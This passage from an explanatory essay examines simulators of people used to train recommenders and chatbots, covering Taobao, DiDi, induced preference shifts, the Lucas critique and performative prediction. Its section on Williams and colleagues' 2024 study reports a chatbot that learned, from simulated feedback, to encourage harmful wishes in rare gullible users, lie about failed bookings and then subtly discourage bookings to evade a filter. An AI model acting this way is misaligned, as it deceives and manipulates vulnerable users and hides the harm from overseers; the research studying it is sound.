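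People's answers keep the estimate unbiased, and the simulator only reduces its variance. The reduction depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and real answers within a condition. With a very large simulated group and the best weight, the variance falls by the fraction $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the number of participants needed by about half, while one of 0.3 would cut it by 9%. Hullman and colleagues expect the reduction to be modest where behaviour varies a lot. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several estimators of this kind improve precision and how to divide a budget between people and simulations.

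The method also requires that the participants be a random sample of the population in question and that they actually receive the treatment. A thousand simulated residents can make a small trial of the letter more precise but can't replace it.

Simulation is still useful before any people take part. Researchers can simulate fifty letters and try the most promising five on residents. This only requires the ranking to be roughly right, and doubling every effect leaves the ranking unchanged. Because of the simulation optimization bias, researchers should expect the letter that does best in simulation to do less well with residents.

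### Which effects an experiment can calibrate

Experimenters can calibrate a simulated effect when they can assign the treatment at random, see the outcome before conditions change, and recruit the people whom the policy will serve. Many effects that matter to a shop or an assistant meet these conditions, such as how customers react to a price, a reworded question or a shorter reply. If a simulator gets one of these effects wrong, data from untreated people alone can't correct it, but once someone runs the trial, the error can be corrected with enough work.

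The comparison with a robot fails here because no equation of motion relates the effect of one letter to that of another. A trial of the drought letter calibrates the simulated effect of that letter, but a letter with a different argument may need its own trial.

A series of similar experiments can partly fill this gap. If a model's predictions have been about twice too large in dozens of American survey experiments, halving its prediction for the next one is reasonable, and researchers can check the correction on experiments they set aside. Applying that correction to actions or to other countries would be risky. In Li and Ji's main data, differences between countries explained at most 1.6% of the variation in the error for answers, but 12% to 16% for effects.

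Long interactions make the trials impractical. An assistant that can choose among ten kinds of reply at each of five turns has 100,000 possible sequences, and the effect of the fifth reply may depend on the first four. Developers can test a few complete policies on people, but they have to trust the simulator for nearly all the others. If a policy would put people in situations that no record covers, developers have no data for calibrating the simulator until someone observes people in those situations.

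## Recommenders and chatbots that change what their users want

A recommender is a program that chooses which products, videos or posts to show each person. Companies that run recommenders have records of hundreds of millions of choices, far more than an experimenter could collect, and some have used these records to build simulators of their users. But the records only cover what earlier recommenders showed, and a new recommender may change what people want after some months.

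### Virtual shoppers on Taobao

When a customer searches on Taobao, Alibaba's online shop, the search engine ranks the matching goods and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a ranking policy in a simulator because trial and error with real customers would have cost sales.

They first let a random policy rank goods for some real Taobao customers and recorded about 400 million interactions. From these records, one neural network learned to generate customers and their searches, and another learned how customers respond to a page. They fitted a model of the search engine at the same time, so that the simulated customers would respond sensibly to more than one engine.

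The simulator was more accurate when a new policy resembled the one behind the records, but a very similar policy would hardly sell more than the old one. The researchers therefore put a soft limit on how far the policy could move. An action here is a list of numbers that determines the ranking. Most recorded actions had a small length $\lVert a\rVert$ (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers), so the researchers reduced the reward for longer ones:

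$$r'(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{1+\rho\,\max\{\lVert a\rVert-\mu,\,0\}}$$

The original reward $r$ is 1 if the customer buys something and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\rho=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, so a purchase after an action of length 1.01 earned a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Length only roughly measures how far an action is from past behaviour, because a short action can still be unlike any recorded one.

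In live tests on Taobao, the policy trained with this limit always sold more than one trained without it. It also beat two policies that learned directly from the records, without a simulator. Its result pages led to a purchase 10.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two. This is good evidence that a simulator of people can train a policy that works on people, at least when there are plenty of records and the policy stays close to them.

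The tests measured sales, and the simulator could not have predicted any lasting effect on customers. When a simulated customer buys something or leaves, the simulator draws the next customer from a fixed distribution, whatever the engine did. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes Virtual Taobao because the engine's actions have no effect on the user's next round. This simplification may do little harm in a search that lasts a few minutes, but it would matter for a feed that someone opens every day.

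The customer model also went out of date. Shi and colleagues trained a policy on one day's records and tested it in simulators built from later records. The policy's advantage over random ranking shrank within a month, and by then a policy trained with a simpler customer model did worse than random.

### Fifteen simulators instead of one

*Synthetic Data and Simulators for Recommendation Systems* (Lesnikowski, de Souza Pereira Moreira and colleagues, 2021) suggests borrowing domain randomization from robotics. Developers would vary the simulated users' browsing time, budgets and spending habits, even beyond realistic values. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) also describes transfer from simulators to real users as possible but needing more work.

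*Sim2Rec* (2023) applied a version of this at the ride-hailing company DiDi, where the users were drivers. The researchers trained fifteen simulators on the company's records, then trained one policy with memory across all of them. The policy estimates how a driver tends to respond from that driver's past behaviour, much as OpenAI's robot hand estimated the size of a block. The simulators were built with a method from *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2019), which accounts for hidden factors that affect both the company's offers and the drivers' responses. For example, rain might lead a company to offer bonuses and also bring drivers more orders. A model that ignored the rain would attribute all the extra orders to the bonuses.

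*Sim2Rec* reports an improvement of 6.9% in a seven-day live test, against 0.1% for the comparison. Like the Taobao result, this one comes from real people, but a week is too short to reveal slow changes in what they want.

Training on several simulators protects only against errors that differ between them. When the researchers changed the actions they fed into the simulators and examined the predicted responses, they found shared errors. All fifteen simulators had learned from the same company's records, so they could easily make the same errors in situations those records didn't cover.

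Developers have continued to build such simulators. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one as an alternative to live tests. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a simulator to forecast the effects of a new policy, provided the records are varied and the policy isn't radically different from those already in use. Language models now simulate the users too, as in *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation* (2025). *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) simulates how a shopper's interest narrows from a broad category to one purchase, and judges the simulator by how well it predicts users' choices. This test is useful, but a simulator that passes it can still be badly wrong about a new policy.

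### Three models that fit the same records

Suppose a news app has never shown anyone more than two sensational items a day, and users clicked each of them with probability 0.6. The company is considering a policy that would show ten. Three models agree about the first two items and disagree about the rest:

| Model | Chance of a click on each later item | Clicks per day with two items | Clicks per day with ten items |
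|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 7.6 |

The last column is $2\times0.6+8p$, where $p$ is the chance of a click on a later item. If the records contain $n$ sensational items and $k$ clicks on them, all three models give those clicks the same probability, $0.6^k\,0.4^{\,n-k}$. Ten times as many records would not distinguish the models, so this is a failure in principle. A large neural network fitted to the records would still make a prediction for ten items, but it would depend on the network's design and not on anything users did.

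Users in model A stay equally interested in sensational items however many they see, while users in model B soon tire of them. Users in model C become more interested with exposure, but clicks alone don't show whether their interest has risen only for the day or their taste is changing permanently.

### A policy that searches for susceptible users

The company could use domain randomization and train one policy over A, B and C. Suppose the three kinds of user are equally common and all of them click ordinary items with probability 0.7, so that ten ordinary items bring 7.0 clicks a day. Ten sensational items bring 5.2 on average. A policy without memory does best by showing only ordinary items, because it has to treat everyone alike.

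A policy with memory can do better by testing people. It shows everyone ten sensational items on the first day. Of the last eight, A users click about five, B users about one and C users about six. The next day, it returns the B users to ordinary items and keeps testing the others. After a week, A users have clicked about 34 of the 56 later items and C users about 45, a large enough difference to tell most of them apart. From then on, only the C users get the sensational feed.

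The test loses seven clicks for each A user and five for each B user. Each C user adds 0.6 clicks a day, which makes up for the lost clicks in about 20 days. If the reward is the total number of clicks over several months, successful training will produce a policy that tests for C users.

Domain randomization has worked for the recommender as it does for robots, as measured by clicks. The policy identifies its user and then chooses the feed that gets the most clicks. But it gives users who like a certain kind of item the same feed whether they always liked such items or acquired the taste from the app, because a click counts the same in both cases.

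The policy also can't recognize types of users that the set of models leaves out. Some users might behave exactly like C users for two months and then delete the app in disgust. The policy would treat them as C users until they left, and a better memory wouldn't help, because nothing in their earlier clicks distinguishes them from C users.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar search for susceptible users with a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback on the chatbot's replies. Training made replies with very positive feedback more likely and replies with very negative feedback less likely, and the researchers repeated this over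 several rounds. The conversations, which lasted one or two turns, came from about 128,000 starting points in four kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
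| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others described independent people. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group and behaved appropriately with the vast majority of the others. The result held even when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

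The chatbot used the background text as the news app used a week of clicks. The text also let the chatbot harm a few people with little effect on any average. If a chatbot goes from never encouraging harmful wishes to always doing so with 2% of its users, the overall rate rises by only two percentage points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

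Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so their study can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify such people, even if they are rare. That conclusion only requires some real people to respond roughly as the simulated users do, so it depends less on an exact simulation than a forecast of clicks would.

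The study is weaker evidence about chatbots changing what people want. Most of its simulated users rewarded things they already wanted. The advice task was the only one in which the chatbot influenced a user's action and then benefited from the user's altered reaction, and the researchers call that setup unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, although the effect also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model.

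### Predicting a change of taste before causing it

A company could try to predict how a recommender's policy would change its users and penalize the policy for unwanted changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing both.

They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x$. The product $x^\top u_t$ is the value of the item to the user. Nobody can observe $u_t$ directly, so the researchers assume that they know how people choose an item, given their preferences:

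$$P(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the slate, the selection of items on offer, $P(s_t=x)$ is how common item $x$ is in it, and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks what they value most. Some assumption like this is necessary because $\beta$ multiplies the preferences, so strong preferences with erratic choices produce the same clicks as weak preferences with consistent ones. This is the same problem as with the heavy block and the rough table, and assuming a value for $\beta$ serves the same purpose as weighing the block.

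The method trains a neural network on records of slates and choices to learn how preferences change, rather than assuming it. The network estimates the user's next preferences, the choice formula uses them to predict the next choice, and training brings that prediction closer to the recorded choice. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a slate, then they simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

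The training score for the new recommender is then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t x_t^\top u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\Big].$$

The first term measures how much users value the items they choose, based on their preferences when they choose them. The second term values the same items by the users' initial preferences $u_0$, and the third by the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. A recommender that gives people a taste for something they would have disliked at the start scores lower on the last two terms.

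Carroll and colleagues tested all of this only in simulation, because they could not have checked the estimated preferences of real users. A second simulator stood in for real users, based on an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to push users towards those tastes. The table shows the three parts of the score for recommenders that trained directly with these simulated users.

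| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term value | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-term value, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scores highest if only users' current preferences count. The same items have a slightly negative value when judged by those users' initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this loss but lowered the score in the first column.

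A company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model of users. This model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the total score of the one that changed people most. For this recommender, a long-term one trained in the learned model without a penalty, it estimated a total of 7.17 over the three columns, when the true total was 3.36. For the penalized one, it estimated 15.15, and the true total was 15.52. The overestimate may be partly because the unpenalized recommender had exploited the model's errors during training. But that can't be the whole reason, because the model also overestimated the unpenalized recommender that had trained with the "real" users (8.91 instead of 6.33).

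The test also had favourable data coverage, because its 10,000 recorded sequences came from a mixture of recommenders and every user's preferences changed by the same rule. The researchers expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways, which might require much more, and more varied, data.

Even if we could predict perfectly how a recommender will change its users, we still wouldn't know which changes are bad. Someone who comes to love opera through a recommender may have disliked it at first, and the second term would then penalize the recommender. A random feed also influences its users. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes, and they treat it as a cautious first attempt.

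### Two obstacles to measuring influence

A model needs records of people under a strong influence to learn how that influence changes them. A robotics engineer who lacks the equivalent records for a robot can push it harder and measure what happens.

With people, the first obstacle is ethical. It would be wrong to encourage someone to gamble or take drugs just to calibrate a simulator. Williams and colleagues cite possible ethical problems and cost as reasons for not using real users, and Carroll and colleagues mention the risk of harm from collecting data with unsafe recommenders. Such data may still exist if a company releases a harmful recommender by mistake or for profit, but it would come from people the recommender had already harmed.

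The second obstacle is that nobody can reset a person. Rizvi and Tomar could restart their pendulum for each of the ten measured runs, but a reader who has spent a month on sensational news can't return to their earlier state to try a second feed. A randomized experiment partly solves this problem, because it can estimate the average effect without resetting anyone. It doesn't show what the other feed would have done to a particular reader, and an average can hide a large effect on 2% of readers.

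Companies also can't record most of their users from the beginning, because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues propose to "turn back time" with a second network that estimates a user's initial preferences from later choices and then simulates a different history. This estimate still depends on the assumed choice formula. If a recommender has led people with very different initial tastes to the same preferences, their later choices contain little information about those initial tastes.

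Irreversible change also undermines an explanation of why domain randomization works. The theorem that Chen, Hu and colleagues proved assumes that every state can be reached again from every other. Their paper is about simulators and control problems, so applying this condition to human tastes is an inference beyond it. If it holds, the news app's week of testing is harmless only when users' tastes afterwards return to what they were. If exposure creates a lasting taste, the policy can find out who is susceptible only by causing the change, and by then remembering the result can't help that user, as with the row of doors.

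Many tastes probably do fade. The canteen's regulars might get used to less salt again after a few weeks. In such cases the condition holds, but the theorem's bound grows in proportion to the recovery time, so a guarantee that allows for months of recovery may be too weak to be useful.

### Could ordinary variation and small trials supply the data?

A sensible reply to all this is that companies have many users, who already see different things. Some scroll for hours, some get an unusual feed by chance, and a company can ask volunteers to try a little more. Shi and colleagues' random policy at Taobao shows that deliberate variation is practical on a large scale.

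Ordinary variation is easy to misread, though, because recommenders give more of something to people who already like it. Suppose nobody's taste ever changes, but half the news app's users click sensational items with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6, as in the records. If the app shows a third item only to people who clicked the first two, the share of keen users among them is

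$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.4^2}=0.8,$$

so they click the third item with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.4=0.72$. The click rate seems to rise with exposure, from 0.6 to 0.72, although no one has changed. Lesnikowski and colleagues note that most public datasets lack the information needed to separate users' actual preferences from the effects of what a recommender showed them.

A small trial can separate them. If the company shows a third sensational item to 100 randomly chosen volunteers, the standard error of the click rate is about five percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. One more item of celebrity gossip will hardly hurt anyone. The reply therefore succeeds for the third item.

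The company could go on to a fourth item and a fifth, but each trial gives little evidence about exposure much beyond what it tested. If tastes change slowly, a trial has to last long enough to change them, so it causes the effect people were worried about. Volunteers can reasonably agree to this when the effect is mild and likely to fade. Their consent is a weaker justification when the expected result is addiction, or when the trial impairs the judgement they would need to withdraw.

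Small trials are less informative when few people are susceptible. If 2% of people are susceptible, a trial with 100 volunteers includes two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none. Observing 100 susceptible people would take about 5,000 volunteers. A careful experimenter would also try to exclude people who are easily led or dependent on the product, but these are the people the simulator most needs to be accurate about. The remaining volunteers may behave differently because they know they are in a trial.

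Trials that reduce exposure are easier to justify. A company could give some heavy users of sensational news a calmer feed and see what they click a month later. This would show whether the taste fades, which matters a lot when judging how much harm the old feed does. It wouldn't show how the taste developed, because people may acquire it quickly and lose it slowly.

So ordinary variation and consented trials can supply data on influence that is mild, quick and common. For severe effects, and for many slow or rare ones, a simulator has to extrapolate, and developers can't check the extrapolation without exposing people to the harm. They can still keep a new policy close to situations the records cover, as Shi and colleagues tried to do by limiting actions. But limiting each day's feed isn't enough. A day with two sensational items is within the range of the news app's records, but if those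 records cover only a few weeks per user, they don't show how several years of such days affect a person.

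## Inflation policy and music listeners: people who respond to the rule

People may behave differently under a new policy even if their tastes stay the same. If they know, or think they know, the rule a central bank or a recommender uses to choose its actions, they plan around that rule, and they change their plans when they believe it has changed. Economists ran into this problem when they used models fitted to past data to simulate policies that no government had tried.

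### An inflation trade-off that disappears when used

In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Economists call this relation the Phillips curve, and the large forecasting models of the 1970s implied that a government could use it to raise employment by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that the relation would shift once a government relied on it.

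His model has sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own good but not the general price level. When their price rises, demand for their good may have grown, and then it pays to produce more. Or all prices may be rising together, and then it doesn't. They can't tell which, so they assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. In slightly simplified notation,

$$y_t-\bar y_t=k\,(\pi_t-\pi_t^e),\qquad k=b\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

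where $y_t-\bar y_t$ is how far output is above normal, in percent, $\pi_t$ is inflation and $\pi_t^e$ is the inflation sellers expected. The slope $k$ depends on how much prices vary between markets ($\tau^2$), how unpredictable the general price level is ($\sigma^2$), and how readily sellers move production to times when their price seems good ($b$). High output goes with low unemployment, so this is a Phillips curve.

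Suppose $k=0.5$ and inflation has varied around 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data finds that the percentage by which output exceeds normal equals 0.5 times inflation, minus 1. The government then aims for 6% inflation every year, and the fitted line predicts that output will stay 2% above normal permanently. Output may rise at first. But once sellers expect 6%, inflation no longer exceeds what they expect, and output returns to normal. The line now has an intercept of −3 instead of −1. The slope can change as well. If $\tau^2=1$ and the new policy makes prices so erratic that $\sigma^2$ rises from 1 to 3, sellers learn that a higher price is weak evidence about their own market, and $k$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

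The original data and the fit were sound, and another fifty years at 2% would only have confirmed the line. Lucas accepts that such models made good short-term forecasts, but argues that this success is no evidence that they can predict the results of a different policy. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for buying machinery illustrates how much the effect of the same government action can depend on the rule firms think the government is following. If firms think the credit is permanent, they buy somewhat more machinery because it has become cheaper for good. If they expect the credit to vanish next year, they hurry to buy now. Lucas compares a credit that firms believe to be permanent with one that is usually absent for five years and then lasts for one. Switching on the temporary credit raises investment about 4.5 times as much, assuming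 that firms can complete all their purchases within a year. He says the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if they took longer.

These are calculations from models, and the shift can be slow in practice. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard examined what happened after the US Federal Reserve changed its policy in October 1979 to bring down inflation. He found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but substantial evidence of a direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Perhaps investors in long-term bonds, who lose money if they misjudge future policy, revise their expectations sooner than people who set wages and prices. We can't tell from the critique alone how far or how fast a particular relation will move.

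### Listeners who rated songs for the algorithm

In inflation data, it is hard to separate the effect of people's beliefs about a policy from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of beliefs by changing only what people believed about a music recommender.

They start from a model of a listener who hears song $Z_t$ and responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as listening to the end or pressing "like". The listener's enjoyment is $U(Z_t,B_t)$. A naive listener does whatever is most enjoyable now. A strategic listener chooses a way of behaving that maximizes

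$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\Big]$$

over $T$ songs, where the later songs depend on what the listener thinks the algorithm does with their behaviour. Pressing "like" doesn't make the current song sound any better, so for a strategic listener its value lies in the songs that may follow. The function $U$ is the same for both listeners. This makes strategic behaviour different from the changes of taste that a recommender may cause.

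The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people online, of whom 657 remained after checks for technical problems, inattention and extreme values. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player had no recommendation algorithm and picked every song at random, regardless of what people did. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, a third of the participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no such information.

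| What participants believed | Change in the number of songs they liked or disliked |
|---|---|
| The algorithm attends to likes, compared with no information | +2.9 |
| The algorithm attends to listening time, compared with no information | −3.0 |
| Personal recommendations will follow, compared with none | +3.6 |

The group that read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by the group that read about listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations also skipped more songs within five seconds and clicked more on the player's other controls.

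Some of this could be because people who read about likes pressed "like" to please the experimenter. Cen and colleagues reply that the group that read about listening time used likes less, even though its text never mentioned them, and that no participants were told the player recorded other clicks. These are good points, but reading about listening time may have drawn people's attention away from the buttons.

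Other results fit the idea of strategic listeners less well. The information had no significant effect on average listening time or quick skips. It should also have mattered more to people who were expecting recommendations, because only they had something to gain, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. They suggest that people brought habits from services like Spotify. If so, many participants were doing what they normally do when they think an algorithm is tracking what they do, rather than working out a plan for this particular player.

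In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on services they use, 28% described none and the rest gave unclear answers. One participant disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more rock. Others kept several accounts, or used private browsing so that a passing interest wouldn't affect their recommendations. The percentages are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

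For a user simulator, it hardly matters whether the cause was strategy, habit or obedience. A simulator fitted to the people who read that the algorithm used likes would predict nearly twice as many ratings as were given by the people who read that it used listening time. Both groups had the same pool of songs and the same buttons, so the first group's records covered every situation on the screen but included nobody who believed something else about the algorithm.

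The study is limited because participants read an explicit statement about the algorithm, whereas most users have to guess how it works from experience, and because a few minutes of music matter less to people than their news or income. But it shows that people's behaviour can depend on what they believe the rule is, even when the recommender's actions don't change.

### The response map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues generalize such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, claims that all predictions about people are performative. That seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody hears or acts on cannot change anything.

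Ordinary machine learning looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average error on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a response map $\mathcal D(\theta)$, the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes when the model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. A model's performative risk is its expected error on the data that it brings about:

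$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is one person's data and $\ell$ the error, or loss. The performative optimum is the $\theta$ with the smallest risk.

Developers rarely know the response map, so they usually retrain. They release a model, collect data, fit a new model to those data and release that one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

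This process may reach a model that retraining no longer changes, called a stable point. That model is the best one for the data people produce while it is in use.

### Retraining on a coin that reacts

The paper's example, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, can also describe the bank. Let $x=+1$ for applicants with a steady job and $x=-1$ for the others. The chance that an applicant repays is $0.5+(0.2+0.25\theta)x$, and the bank's model predicts $0.5+\theta x$. With a larger $\theta$, the bank distinguishes more sharply between the two groups. It gives applicants with steady jobs better terms, which help them repay, and the others worse terms. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise.

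The bank begins with $\theta=0$ and predicts a 50% repayment rate for everyone. 70% of those with steady jobs repay, and 30% of the others do, so the best fit is $\theta=0.2$. But when the bank uses that model, the rates change to 75% and 25%, so the next fit is 0.25, and so on.

| Model in use | Predicted repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, steady job | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0$ | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
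| $\theta=0.2$ | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| $\theta=0.25$ | 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
| $\theta=0.2625$ | 76.25% | 76.56% | 0.179 |
| Stable point, $\theta\approx0.267$ | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimum, $\theta=0.4$ | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining converges to the stable point, $0.2/(1-0.25)$, where the predictions are exactly right, but the optimum is $0.2/(1-2\times0.25)=0.4$, where the predictions are off by ten percentage points.

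To see why, let $p$ be the actual chance of repayment and $\hat p$ the predicted one. The average loss is

$$(p-\hat p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first part is the error in the prediction. The second is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect prediction, and it shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. When the bank retrains, it treats $p$ as given by the latest data, so it can only reduce the first part. But a larger $\theta$ also moves the repayment rates further apart, which makes outcomes less uncertain. At the optimum, the first part rises from 0 to 0.01, while the second falls from about 0.179 to 0.16. The bank never finds this improvement by retraining, because at each step it compares models on data that only one of them produced.

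The applicants may prefer that the bank doesn't find the optimum, where 20% of people without steady jobs repay, compared with 23.3% at the stable point. The bank's predictions have a lower average loss at the optimum partly because its loan terms cause more of these people to default. A model with the lowest performative risk is therefore best only by the chosen loss. In other cases, the purpose of a prediction is to influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it, where a prediction that comes true means prevention has failed.

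### When retraining settles

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues call a response map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for every two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The distance $W_1$ treats the two distributions as heaps of sand and measures the least work, amount times distance, that would turn one heap into the other. A small $\varepsilon$ means that a small change to the model changes people's data only a little.

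They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Both limits must exist, and $\gamma$ must be above zero. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance.

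If any of these conditions fails, retraining may go on forever. This could happen to an app that tells all drivers each morning whether a road will be busy. If it predicts a jam, they stay away and the road is empty. After retraining on that result, it predicts an empty road, so everyone comes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a mathematical version in which the outcome jumps as soon as the prediction passes one half. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists.

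When people react weakly, the stable point and the optimum are also close together, and retraining is nearly as good as knowing the response map. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two points can otherwise be far apart, and they give conditions under which an algorithm can minimize the performative risk directly. But the developer then needs to learn both what the data look like under the current model and how they change when the model changes.

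The table tennis researchers were doing a form of retraining when they refitted their human model. They stopped when the changes to the model became small, a test that can at best detect a stable point. A robot that played quite differently might still have had longer rallies.

The theory also assumes that the response map stays fixed, so that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails for players who improve with practice and users whose tastes keep changing, so the convergence result offers no guarantee for them.

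### What old data leave open

The Lucas critique and the response map both support the argument that some failures to simulate people are failures in principle. Data gathered under old policies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ provide estimates of $\mathcal D(\theta_1),\dots,\mathcal D(\theta_n)$, but they do not determine $\mathcal D(\theta')$ for a new policy $\theta'$ without a further assumption connecting it to the others. Without that assumption, more data from the old policies make the existing estimates more precise but do not narrow the possibilities for $\mathcal D(\theta')$.

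The bank example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose the bank used $\theta=0$ and $\theta=0.2$ and saw repayment rates of 70% and 75% among people with steady jobs. If it assumes that the rate rises in a straight line with $\theta$, it can calculate the slope of 0.25 and go to the optimum without more rounds of retraining. But perhaps better terms stop helping once $\theta$ passes 0.25, and the rate stays at about 76%. Both possibilities fit the old data perfectly, but a few hundred loans under $\theta=0.4$ would probably distinguish them.

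So the argument shows that predicting how people will respond to a new policy takes either an assumption or a trial of that policy, not that their responses are unpredictable. The argument applies to robots too, but an engineer can calculate a lot about how a walking robot would run, because the laws of motion hold at every speed and other experiments have tested them thoroughly. Anyone defending a simulation of people under new policies has to find assumptions that connect old policies to new ones about as reliably as those laws connect walking to running.

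### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election forecasts, showed that a published forecast of human behaviour doesn't necessarily defeat itself when people react to it. Some social scientists had worried that it must.

Suppose 60% of voters would support a proposal if nobody published a poll. For every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, a quarter of a point of that support disappears, because some supporters think the vote is safe and stay at home. If the forecast is $f$, the result is

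$$R(f)=0.6-0.25\,(f-0.5).$$

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the result will be 57.5%, but a forecast of 58% will be correct because $R(0.58)=0.58$. A correct forecast exists whenever the result $R(f)$ changes continuously with the published forecast $f$. The result can't be below 0% or above 100%, so $R(f)-f$ is at least zero when $f=0$ and at most zero when $f=1$, and it must equal zero for some $f$ from 0 to 1. The proof fails for the traffic-prediction app only because its drivers' reaction is discontinuous.

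This refutes the claim that reflexivity makes correct public forecasts impossible, but it gives a developer of simulators only limited help. The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but doesn't identify it. To find it, the pollster has to know the reaction $R$, at least near the answer, or publish successive forecasts and watch the results, which an election doesn't allow. There may also be several correct forecasts. If a bank will fail only when depositors expect it to, either a forecast of failure or a forecast of survival would come true.

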